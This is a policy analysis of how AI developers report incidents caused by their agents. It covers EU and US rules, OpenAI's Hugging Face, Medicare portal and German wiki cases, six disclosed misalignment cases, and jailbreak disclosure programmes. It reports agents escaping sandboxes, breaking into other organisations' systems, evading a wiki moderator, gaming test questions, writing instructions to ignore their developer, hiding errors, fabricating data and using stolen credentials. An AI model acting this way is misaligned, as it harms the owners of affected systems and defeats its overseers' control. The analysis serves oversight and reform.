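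The Commission told Soares that developers must assess and reduce risks from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier has said that the law applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* But four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development.

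The exemption seems weaker for this breach than for some others. The agents ran on two models, and OpenAI described only one as pre-release, so the exemption may not cover the actions of the other, GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident also affected a real company's live systems. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around when a company places something on the market. If a future breach involves only an unreleased model, the developer will have a stronger argument that it doesn't have to report it. This is worrying because developers often test their most capable models before release, with some safeguards turned off.

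### What OpenAI reported to the EU

On 23 July Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission of the Hugging Face breach, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials later said OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before the public found out. OpenAI went public on 21 July, one day after it connected its agents to the attack, so it apparently met the code's five-day deadline comfortably.

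It is less certain that this notification was a formal serious-incident report. Regnier did not call it one. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* treats the breach as something OpenAI had reported to the AI Office, and contrasts it with an incident the company had not reported.

That unreported incident involved RubyGems, an online registry of software. Independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that the company could not confirm the claims about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the incident probably was not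 serious enough to require a report. Even if the researchers are right that the agents attempted an attack, it may not have caused the kind of harm that the Act's definition requires.

OpenAI has also reported an incident that looks less serious than the Hugging Face breach. Between May and July its agents used a German wiki for software developers as a message board. Outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). On 7 September Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki. (Euractiv wrote 11 days later that it had not, but Regnier's statement on the record is better evidence.)

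Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, could not match the wiki incident to any part of the Act's definition. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and messages on a little-used website fall well short of serious harm to property. OpenAI may have reported it anyway because the code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which lowers the legal risk for a company that is unsure whether an event qualifies. The Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent it promptly or only after the researchers had found its agents.

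The AI Office can also ask follow-up questions, which is useful when a first report lacks detail. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In the United States, fuller answers have depended on separate investigations, such as the one in which Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI.

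However, the office employs about 125 people, which Benifei considers nowhere near enough. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, notes that the office can restrict or recall a model on the European market, but a company can answer that it has already shut that model down and is using a different one. He suggests that regulators should be able to require precautions for future tests, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed the problem.

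### The gap in US federal law

No federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models, CNA explained in September 2026. Some general laws cover part of the gap:

- **Securities rules.** A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The clock starts with that decision, not with the discovery of the incident.
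- **Data-breach laws.** All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. Some federal laws add duties for industries such as healthcare and finance.
- **Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that conceals known dangers or makes false claims about its safeguards. This punishes deception after the fact and does not create a deadline for reporting.

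These rules protect investors, customers and people whose data has leaked, but they do little to help a government learn what the newest models are doing. If an agent breaks into another company, that company may have to notify its customers, while the agent's developer may not have to notify anyone. If the agent escapes a test without exposing personal data or affecting investors, the law may not require any report.

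The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would fill much of this gap. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents were behind the breach. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations would have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Three of the bill's four triggers do not require harm:

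- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights
- a model deceives its own developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit this
- the developer loses control of a model

Under this bill, the Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable as a loss of control, even without proof of deception or catastrophic risk. The agents' takeover of an internal server on 5 July might have been reportable too. But the bill does not make clear whether every escape from a test environment counts as a loss of control. A developer that had already shut the agents down could also argue that it had regained control before the deadline.

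The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model, including one that a company uses only internally, for up to 45 days at first. The Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, so most incident reports would not lead to a suspension. The bill requires only slightly more detail in a report than California's law, which also requires little. Officials would have little means of finding out more, because the bill gives them no power to demand documents or testimony.

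The bill would replace state incident-reporting laws with a national standard, so developers would not have to prepare different reports for each state. California's Office of Emergency Services can already let developers follow federal rules instead of the state's, but only if the federal rules are at least as strict.

By mid-September, Congress had not created any general duty to report dangerous AI behaviour, so the state laws remain the main source of mandatory reports in the United States.

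### Should the triggers be broad or narrow?

The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad triggers could make serious reports harder to spot and that rushed deadlines could make reports unreliable. The second warning fits the Hugging Face case, because on the day OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, it could not have fully explained why they had done it.

Arnold and Llerena reply that narrow triggers have a worse fault, because a developer that is unsure whether an event meets them may never send the information that would have settled the question. Deciding whether an event shows deception or an increase in catastrophic risk requires investigation, and reports exist partly so that governments can make that judgement.

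One proposal would make an event reportable if it is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. Such events would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and failures of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would still require a report, but an event could be reportable without either. An agency could revise the list of reportable events, since a type of event may become less informative once experts understand it.

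Arnold and Llerena partly agree with the Forum about deadlines. Only a small share of incidents need a rapid response from the police or other authorities, and they think even an event like the Hugging Face breach may allow more time for reporting. Where a full report would distract engineers from containing the damage, the law could require a simple notice first and the details after the company resolves the incident, or when officials request them.

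This largely answers the Forum's concern about unreliable reports. A company can state within three days that its agents entered another company's servers, even if it needs two months to explain why. The EU's code already works similarly, with a first report, regular updates and a final analysis.

The concern about volume is harder to dismiss, but short notices make it more manageable. Suppose, for illustration, five developers each send 200 notices a year and an official needs an hour to read each one. Reading all 1,000 would take one person a little over half a working year. If the law instead required a complete analysis every time, and each took 40 hours to assess, the agency would need about 22 people. Even with short notices, a tired official may overlook an important one. A form could reduce this risk by asking a few factual questions, such as whether an agent reached another organisation's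 systems, so that officials can sort the notices by urgency.

Short notices alone would give governments too little information about serious cases. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would have needed to know about the Hugging Face breach, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had received, whether OpenAI had seen earlier warnings, and how it planned to restart its tests. A report under California's law could omit all of this and still be complete. Arnold and Llerena therefore propose combining the broader trigger with powers to investigate, so that an agency could demand these details in the few cases that justify the work.

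The EU's code offers another compromise for near misses. Hennis explains that companies do not have to report them but must consider them when identifying risks, and must reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks have become unacceptable. This limits the number of reports, but regulators then depend on each company to recognise its own near misses.

Arnold and Llerena's trigger for "unexpected" behaviour has a similar weakness. After the spring of 2026, a developer could say that it now expects agents to try to escape tests, so another escape would not be unexpected. Triggers based on observable acts would leave less room for this argument. A law could require a brief notice whenever an agent crosses a boundary its developer set, uses credentials it was not given, or interferes with a monitor. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to send a notice after its responders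 found on 5 July that agents had taken over a server, even if no one at the company understood what the agents were trying to do.

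## How soon should affected organisations and the public be told?

Reporting laws set deadlines for telling regulators, but an organisation that an AI agent has broken into often depends on the developer to tell it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that Services Australia runs for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the agency until 10 September.

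### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct the events. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had also read parts of the portal's program files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

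OpenAI was slow to detect the intrusion. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The team found it only because the Hugging Face attack had led the company to review its agents' past activity. The review covered 50 petabytes of data, from which AI selected material for people to examine, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

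OpenAI then waited at least another 29 days before emailing the agency. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, has acknowledged that the company should have been much faster. During that time the portal presumably still had the flaw the agent had used. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between someone detecting a flaw and someone exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If he is right, 29 days was about 70 times as long as an attacker would have needed, although this matters only if an attacker had also found the flaw.

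There was also no agreed contact. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42am in a mailbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They began checking the flaw after the weekend and confirmed it on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email. OpenAI had access to more senior people, since Sam Altman had met the deputy prime minister about a week before the email, though nothing shows that he knew about the breach at the time.

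OpenAI may have chosen the mailbox because of its policy for reporting software flaws, which is generally to follow the recipient's own procedure and which lists security email addresses among OpenAI's preferred channels. The email described a "security vulnerability", but nobody has confirmed that the policy is why OpenAI used the mailbox. An organisation that learns of a flaw needs to repair it. If someone has already used the flaw, the organisation also needs to search for damage and tell its leaders, so the message should go to someone on duty.

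The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion 92 days after it happened. Detection took up to 54 of those days, OpenAI took at least 29 to give notice, and the message took nine to reach the right people. A strict deadline for notice would have shortened only OpenAI's delay. Better monitoring would have sped up detection, and an agreed contact would have got the message to the right people sooner.

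### How the delays compare

The table below gives the main dates for the intrusions and related incidents that developers' agents caused in 2026.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the affected organisation heard | When the public heard | Who published first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, though it had already found the breach itself | 16 July | Hugging Face |
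| German wiki (OpenAI) | 24 May–22 June, with a few more edits in early July | Unknown, probably by 21 June | Unknown | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September | Apparently the Australian government |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Exact dates unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Months after the events | Anthropic |
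| Meta | Exact date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Months after the event | Unknown |
| Three companies (Google) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September | Google |

Only the OpenAI cases have enough firm dates to calculate the delays.

| Case | From the start to the developer's discovery | From discovery to notice | From the start to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 5 days |
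| German wiki | About 28 days | Unknown | 103 days |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | Up to 97 days |

OpenAI gave notice fastest when the victim had already gone public. Hugging Face announced its breach before it knew whose model was responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about a breach that nobody outside OpenAI had noticed. Three cases are too few to establish a motive, and the Hugging Face breach was far more serious, which would justify a faster response.

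Other developers were slow too. The unauthorised visa applications that Anthropic's model filed in May and August became public in October, two to five months later. Late detection probably explains part of the delay for the intrusions at Anthropic and Meta, since several developers found old incidents only after OpenAI's breakout became known.

### The German wiki

The wiki is a harder case because the agents did not need to break into it. DseWiki lets anyone edit its pages and had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Agents doing timed web-research tasks used it to pass one another answers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Some tried to work out how the test generated its questions so they could predict the next ones. They also shared ways of escaping their sandboxes.

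A moderator noticed the edits on 2 June and began deleting them. According to the software developer Simon Willison, the agents detected that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ".

On 21 June someone using OpenAI's office network in San Francisco browsed the wiki, and the editing stopped the next day. This suggests that OpenAI's staff found the agents and shut them down 75 days before the public heard about it, but the company has not confirmed this. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's statement did not say when it had learned of the activity. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which addresses only part of the allegation.

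OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and described it in publications such as system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. It had handled the Hugging Face case as a conventional security incident because its agents had compromised another company's systems. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*, OpenAI also disputed that the wiki activity was hacking. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the distinction is real.

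The distinction between misalignment and a security failure is still a poor way to decide who needs to know. The moderator had to clean up after OpenAI's agents in either case. The escape methods on the wiki were also useful evidence for OpenAI's own security staff. The editing stopped 19 days before other agents began attacking Hugging Face, so a security response in June could have given the company another warning.

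A developer could make two simpler decisions that don't depend on whether the event was a security incident. It should tell an organisation whenever an agent has used that organisation's systems without permission, and it should publish a case whenever other developers or the public could learn from it.

Outsiders continued to find cases that OpenAI had not announced. Fortune (2026) reported that within days of the wiki report, independent researchers had identified several more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had posted messages or shared data. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding new sites. OpenAI said it was still notifying parties its models had affected less significantly.

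OpenAI had an earlier chance to disclose the wiki activity. Nolan reports that after the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked the company whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, it refused to answer. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had used exposed credentials to enter a few accounts on other services, and it promised to notify the services' owners. It added that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach. The statement was probably true, but it gave readers no reason to suspect that thousands of messages were on a public website.

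### OpenAI's disclosure process

On 16 September, 12 days after the wiki report, OpenAI announced a process for disclosing misalignment. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, explain how it works. Any employee may flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
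| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | No fixed deadline |

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating. It may also delay the details for security or legal reasons, or to give someone time to fix a flaw. An employee who thinks the reviewers were wrong to keep a case private can appeal to senior leaders.

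The company disclosed six cases at the same time:

- **Instructions to ignore its developer.** An unreleased model in the GPT-6 Astra family wrote instructions to disregard developer messages into 27 of its context summaries, the notes a model keeps so that it can continue a long task.
- **Concealed mistakes.** During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes telling its later self to hide errors and invent missing data.
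- **Borrowed credentials.** A model searched GitHub, a site where programmers store code, for exposed API keys, which work like passwords for software. It used one without permission, then made up a company's earnings when it could not find the real figures.
- **Public uploads.** On two occasions, in October 2025 and January 2026, models put data and an image on public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
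- **Messages between training runs.** Models used OpenAI's Artifactory server to exchange requests and answers across environments that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.
- **A shared workbook.** Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public sites so that other agents could fetch it, despite instructions to use only local files.

Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the concealed mistakes appeared in roughly 2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's internal summaries. OpenAI cautioned that the six cases are examples and do not measure how often its models misbehave. A security-incident process would probably still miss information these cases contain, since a model that hides its mistakes may not harm anyone outside the company. The earliest case was about 11 months old when OpenAI published it, far outside the new targets.

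The new process would have done little for Services Australia, because its deadlines apply only to publication and not to telling the affected organisation. If OpenAI had put the Medicare breach on the fastest track on 12 August, it would have had to publish by 20 August, or by 28 August on the second track. But a complex case involving a third party generally goes on the third track, which has no deadline. OpenAI has a good reason to take longer to publish such cases, because publishing too early could expose a flaw that the other organisation has not yet repaired, but that does not justify a delay in telling the organisation.

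OpenAI's staff also decide whether a case is significant, which track it belongs on, when a larger investigation is finished and whether to publish an initial notice. Appeals go to senior leaders, and Reuters reported that the company's leadership had kept the wiki case quiet for weeks. An outside reviewer who could see the rejected cases would be a better safeguard. OpenAI could also publish how many cases it puts on each track and how long those cases take, without revealing details that might help an attacker.

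### Notice on suspicion or on confirmation?

Singapore wants to hear about incidents much earlier. On 13 October its national security minister, K. Shanmugam, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details immediately, so that governments could understand events in real time. Lehane replied two days later that OpenAI contacts an affected organisation as soon as it is "confident that we’ve identified something". He did not commit to a timeline and said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one. He added that some governments want a thorough analysis first, while others want to be told immediately.

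The case for early notice is that the affected organisation can often check a suspicion faster than the developer can, because it has the logs and knows which files are supposed to be public. Services Australia confirmed the flaw four days after it first saw OpenAI's email, even with a weekend in between, whereas OpenAI had held its own record of the breach for at least 29 days. The attack on Hugging Face also supports early notice, because OpenAI linked its agents to it only by comparing findings with Hugging Face.

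But a developer cannot pass on every suspicion. Suppose, using invented figures, that software searching old records flags 10,000 agent runs as possible intrusions, and 20 of them are real. A false notice costs the recipient $5,000 in staff time, and an early notice of a real intrusion prevents $200,000 of damage. Notifying everyone would cost recipients about $50 million to prevent $4 million of damage. If a quick check by OpenAI's staff reduced the 10,000 cases to 200 without losing any real ones, notifying all 200 organisations would cost $900,000 and prevent the same damage.

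Under the expected-cost rule, the developer in this example should give notice when the chance of a real intrusion exceeds 5,000/205,000, or about 2.4%. After the quick check the chance is 10%, so the developer should send the notices even though nine in ten would be false alarms. A company that waits until it is "confident" is presumably using a much higher threshold. The rule supports a short human review followed by notice well before the investigation is complete, which falls between Singapore's position and OpenAI's.

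A two-stage notice would make this practical. In the first message, the developer would identify the system and the time of the suspected intrusion, list the network addresses its agent used, and give a phone number for someone who can answer questions. It would also say what it had not yet confirmed. The developer would send a second message by a set date, with either its findings or an explanation of why the suspicion was wrong. Governments that want a full analysis would still get one, without making the others wait for it.

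With a 72-hour deadline for the first message, Services Australia would have heard about the breach by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Reporting in two stages would not have helped OpenAI detect the intrusion or made the agency read its mail sooner. The deadline would also need a clear starting point, because a company that could wait until it felt confident could delay the message for as long as it liked. The 72 hours could start when a reviewer finds records that appear to show an agent running commands on another organisation's system or opening its non-public files.

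The public can usually wait longer than the affected organisation. Messages between Australian officials show they worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. For findings from its review of past activity, OpenAI now lets affected organisations choose whether to be named, and publishes a general account if they decline. This seems a reasonable compromise, since other developers can learn from an anonymous case. But an organisation may want to stay anonymous to avoid embarrassment. A government agency has less claim to anonymity than a private company, because the public pays for its systems and has to trust it with personal data.

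### What Australia and the developers have agreed

Australia's government called the disclosure "inadequate" and ordered a review of the incident in September. *Terms of Reference*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), asked officials to consider reporting thresholds and routes, and what AI companies should have to tell the government. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in early October and said the company would support mandatory reporting. The inquiry recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Such experts might have reported the Medicare breach in August if they had been able to see the results of OpenAI's review.

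In mid-October Lehane said that OpenAI was working with Australia on recommendations for formal reporting protocols. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations from its own review. The main one is cautiously worded and says officials should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty.

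The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. National standards due by the end of 2026 should set out how companies give notice, but in November it was still unclear how long they would have to do so.

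Another recommendation is that officials explore legal protection for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. The government is also considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm, and a company that fears prosecution has a reason to keep quiet about an intrusion nobody else has noticed. Protection for prompt reports would weaken that reason, but it should not fully cover the underlying negligence, or a company could escape responsibility for a reckless test by reporting it quickly.

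Anthropic, Google and Meta do not appear to have published deadlines comparable to OpenAI's six and 12 business days. In October, Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore that covers technical exchanges on incident response. Anthropic and OpenAI told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a duty to report incidents their agents cause, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. They also acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to tell anyone.

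## How do security researchers and developers report flaws to each other?

Many organisations keep a mailbox where outsiders can report security flaws privately, like the one that received OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal. Such a report is usually the first step in coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, on an agreed timetable. AI developers now receive outsiders' reports of flaws in AI models and also report the flaws that their models find in other people's software.

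### How coordinated disclosure works

For an ordinary software flaw, the process usually has five steps:

1. A finder, often an independent researcher, reports the flaw privately to the maintainer, the person or company responsible for the software.
2. The maintainer confirms the flaw, then writes and tests a patch.
3. If the flaw affects several companies' products, a coordinator can contact all of them and help them agree on a date for publication.
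4. Until that date, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it private. Security staff call this period an embargo.
5. The maintainer releases the patch, and the finder may publish the details.

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated reports of flaws since 1988. According to an Aspen Digital paper by four Comcast employees, before there were consistent rules, some researchers published flaws immediately, some companies denied that the flaws existed, and users were harmed. Coordinated disclosure gave companies time to make repairs and researchers some protection from being treated as criminals. The prospect of publication also gives companies more reason to pay for repairs.

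An embargo depends largely on trust. Security staff label messages under the Traffic Light Protocol to show who may see them, but Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* acknowledges that the protocol is not legally binding.

### Why a jailbreak is harder to report than a software bug

A jailbreak is a way to get a model to give help that its safeguards should block. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so a researcher who reports it to only one company may not reach everyone who needs to act. A bug in shared software may also affect thousands of companies, but the software's maintainer can write one patch for all of them.

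A jailbreak may also have no complete fix. A programmer can often correct the faulty code behind a software flaw and check that the attack no longer works, but an AI developer has to retrain the model or add a filter, and a slightly different version of the jailbreak may still succeed. A broader filter may refuse legitimate requests.

Google has argued against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, saying that fixes take long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a developer has seen a few examples. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of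 harmful request, in two of four leading models. Fixing that many one at a time would achieve little, but reports would still provide useful examples for a broader fix.

A published jailbreak can be dangerous immediately because people without technical skill may be able to copy it. But AI developers can change a model on their own servers for every user at once, while most software maintainers have to wait for users to install a patch. Developers lose this advantage if they have released the model's weights, because people can keep running the old version.

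### Where outsiders can report a jailbreak

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Some are bug bounties, which pay researchers for reports. Several require a non-disclosure agreement.

| Developer | Route | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyberattacks | Open programme for jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | No payment and no NDA; researchers agree the timing of publication with Anthropic and may tell other developers |
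| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bug bounty | Researchers must be accepted and sign an NDA, which covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed |
| OpenAI, the same weapons | Bug bounty | Researchers must be accepted and sign an NDA, which covers all prompts, findings and communications |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No promise of action |
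| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | No promise of a reply |
| Meta | None in its vulnerability programme | Jailbreaks are out of scope |

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty also accepts some reports about safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities, such as planted text that takes control of a user's agent. SecurityWeek reports that the program pays up to $7,500 for serious problems that researchers can reproduce consistently.

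The NDAs are partly justified, since a working jailbreak should stay secret until the developer has dealt with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that the agreements last indefinitely and may stop a researcher from telling other companies whose models have the same weakness. The agreements also prevent governments and the public from learning how often safeguards fail.

Developers can offer better terms, as Anthropic does in its cyber programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak. Rules on weapons may also be stricter because instructions for making a chemical weapon remain dangerous after the developer has fixed the jailbreak that produced them. That is a good reason to keep the model's answers secret permanently, but not to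 ban researchers permanently from mentioning that the jailbreak existed.

Researchers who work outside these programmes take a legal risk. Testing whether a model will give harmful answers usually breaks the developer's usage policy. Many companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. This promise, called a safe harbour, may not cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude them from their security programmes.

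A researcher may also get no answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that developers may ignore reports because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them for negligence. This is plausible, but one unanswered email does not establish a motive. SpaceXAI may have had too few staff to answer the mailbox.

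### Proposals for safer reporting

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year and publish the criteria they use to grade them. An independent expert would hear appeals. Researchers would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but after a fix or a set period they could describe their work in general terms. They could also tell governments and other affected developers about a flaw at any time. A safe harbour that expressly covers good-faith jailbreak testing would complement these changes, since better reporting channels do little for researchers who fear losing an account or being sued.

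For the longer term, they propose an independent organisation that would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected developer at once and agree a date for disclosure. It would also publish how long each company takes to fix flaws. Developers now grade reports themselves and have a reason to understate the severity of those reports. Anthropic and several other companies have published a shared severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which could make independent grading easier.

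In July 2026, researchers from six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. This avoids building a new organisation, but it depends on developers choosing to respond. A central body would also hold many working jailbreaks, which a single break-in could expose. It could reduce this risk by deleting full prompts once developers have confirmed a fix.

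### How developers report flaws in other people's software

In June 2025, OpenAI published its policy for reporting flaws in other companies' software. If an automated system finds a flaw, a security engineer must review the report before OpenAI sends it. OpenAI first reports the flaw privately and usually makes it public only if the software's maintainer agrees.

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no fixed deadline for publication, because the company expects its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to repair. OpenAI can still publish without the maintainer's consent if attackers are using the flaw, or if the maintainer cannot be reached or has not acted diligently. It can also inform government agencies and national response teams.

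This flexibility helps maintainers working on a difficult repair, but it puts less pressure on those doing nothing. A default deadline, with extensions for maintainers who can show progress, would keep most of the benefit and give users more certainty that somebody will act.

Developers also decide who may use their best models to search for flaws. Anthropic gave a select group access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar programme, according to Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet*. The Comcast employees argue in their Aspen Digital paper that individual companies should not make this choice alone, because industries without access could stay exposed while others fix their flaws. They propose publishing the eligibility criteria and expanding access in phases. Comcast operates communications networks and could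 benefit from such a scheme, but the point about unprotected industries is still a good one.

### The PHP flaws

OpenAI's largest test of coordinated disclosure so far involved PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. Two flaws in PHP could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

@IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* reports that PHP's developers had seen signs of one flaw in 2024. Nobody had shown how to attack it, and the proposed fixes risked breaking existing programs or creating new weaknesses. PHP's security team tried to reach a consensus among the developers but stalled. The case became urgent only when researchers using AI showed that an attack was possible.

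The chronology below combines @IT's account with the PHP Foundation's, which Mynavi News reported in *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). The 17 October entry comes from TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*.

| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | The security firm Calif begins an audit of PHP |
| 11 August | Calif reports a working attack, and OpenAI independently identifies the same cause |
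| 24 August and 18 September | The security firm Wiz, and then OpenAI, report further ways to attack |
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy server records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers spread online, along with false details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | The PHP project announces a patch and brings its release forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of an attack |
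| 21 October, 07:41 | The software company Chainguard releases patched copies early |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP project releases the patch |

The maintainers had 71 days under the embargo, starting from the first report of a working attack. They needed much of that time because the repair required major changes to PHP's core, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. The last day went badly, but the patch was nearly ready by then, whereas a leak in August would have left users without one.

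### OpenAI's five-stage plan

On the day of the release, OpenAI proposed a standard process for critical flaws in widely used software. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* sets out its stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a patch. They also use advanced AI models to look for ways around the patch and for related flaws.
2. Some affected organisations get a head start. A hosting company might test a temporary defence, for example, while a security company writes filters to block attacks.
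3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Once the patch and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and help people to install the patch.

Who gets early access depends on whether an organisation protects others, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep information secret. OpenAI says the same criteria should apply to all comparable organisations. The maintainers make the final choice. Each recipient gets only the information it needs, which might be signs of an attack to look for or a working demonstration.

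In the PHP case, OpenAI and its partners contacted the White House's Super Intelligence Force, the Office of the National Cyber Director, CISA and agencies abroad. Under the plan, governments learn of a flaw after some private companies but before the wider group of operators. Waiting until the responders understand the flaw makes the warning more useful. It also leaves less time for a government to exploit the flaw. The United States and others have set up formal procedures to manage this conflict of interest.

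But governments also run websites. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that Dutch government services and Australia's national cybersecurity site went offline as a precaution in October. Agencies that defend government systems seem to meet OpenAI's criteria for the second stage, so there is a good case for including them earlier.

### How many people should know before the patch?

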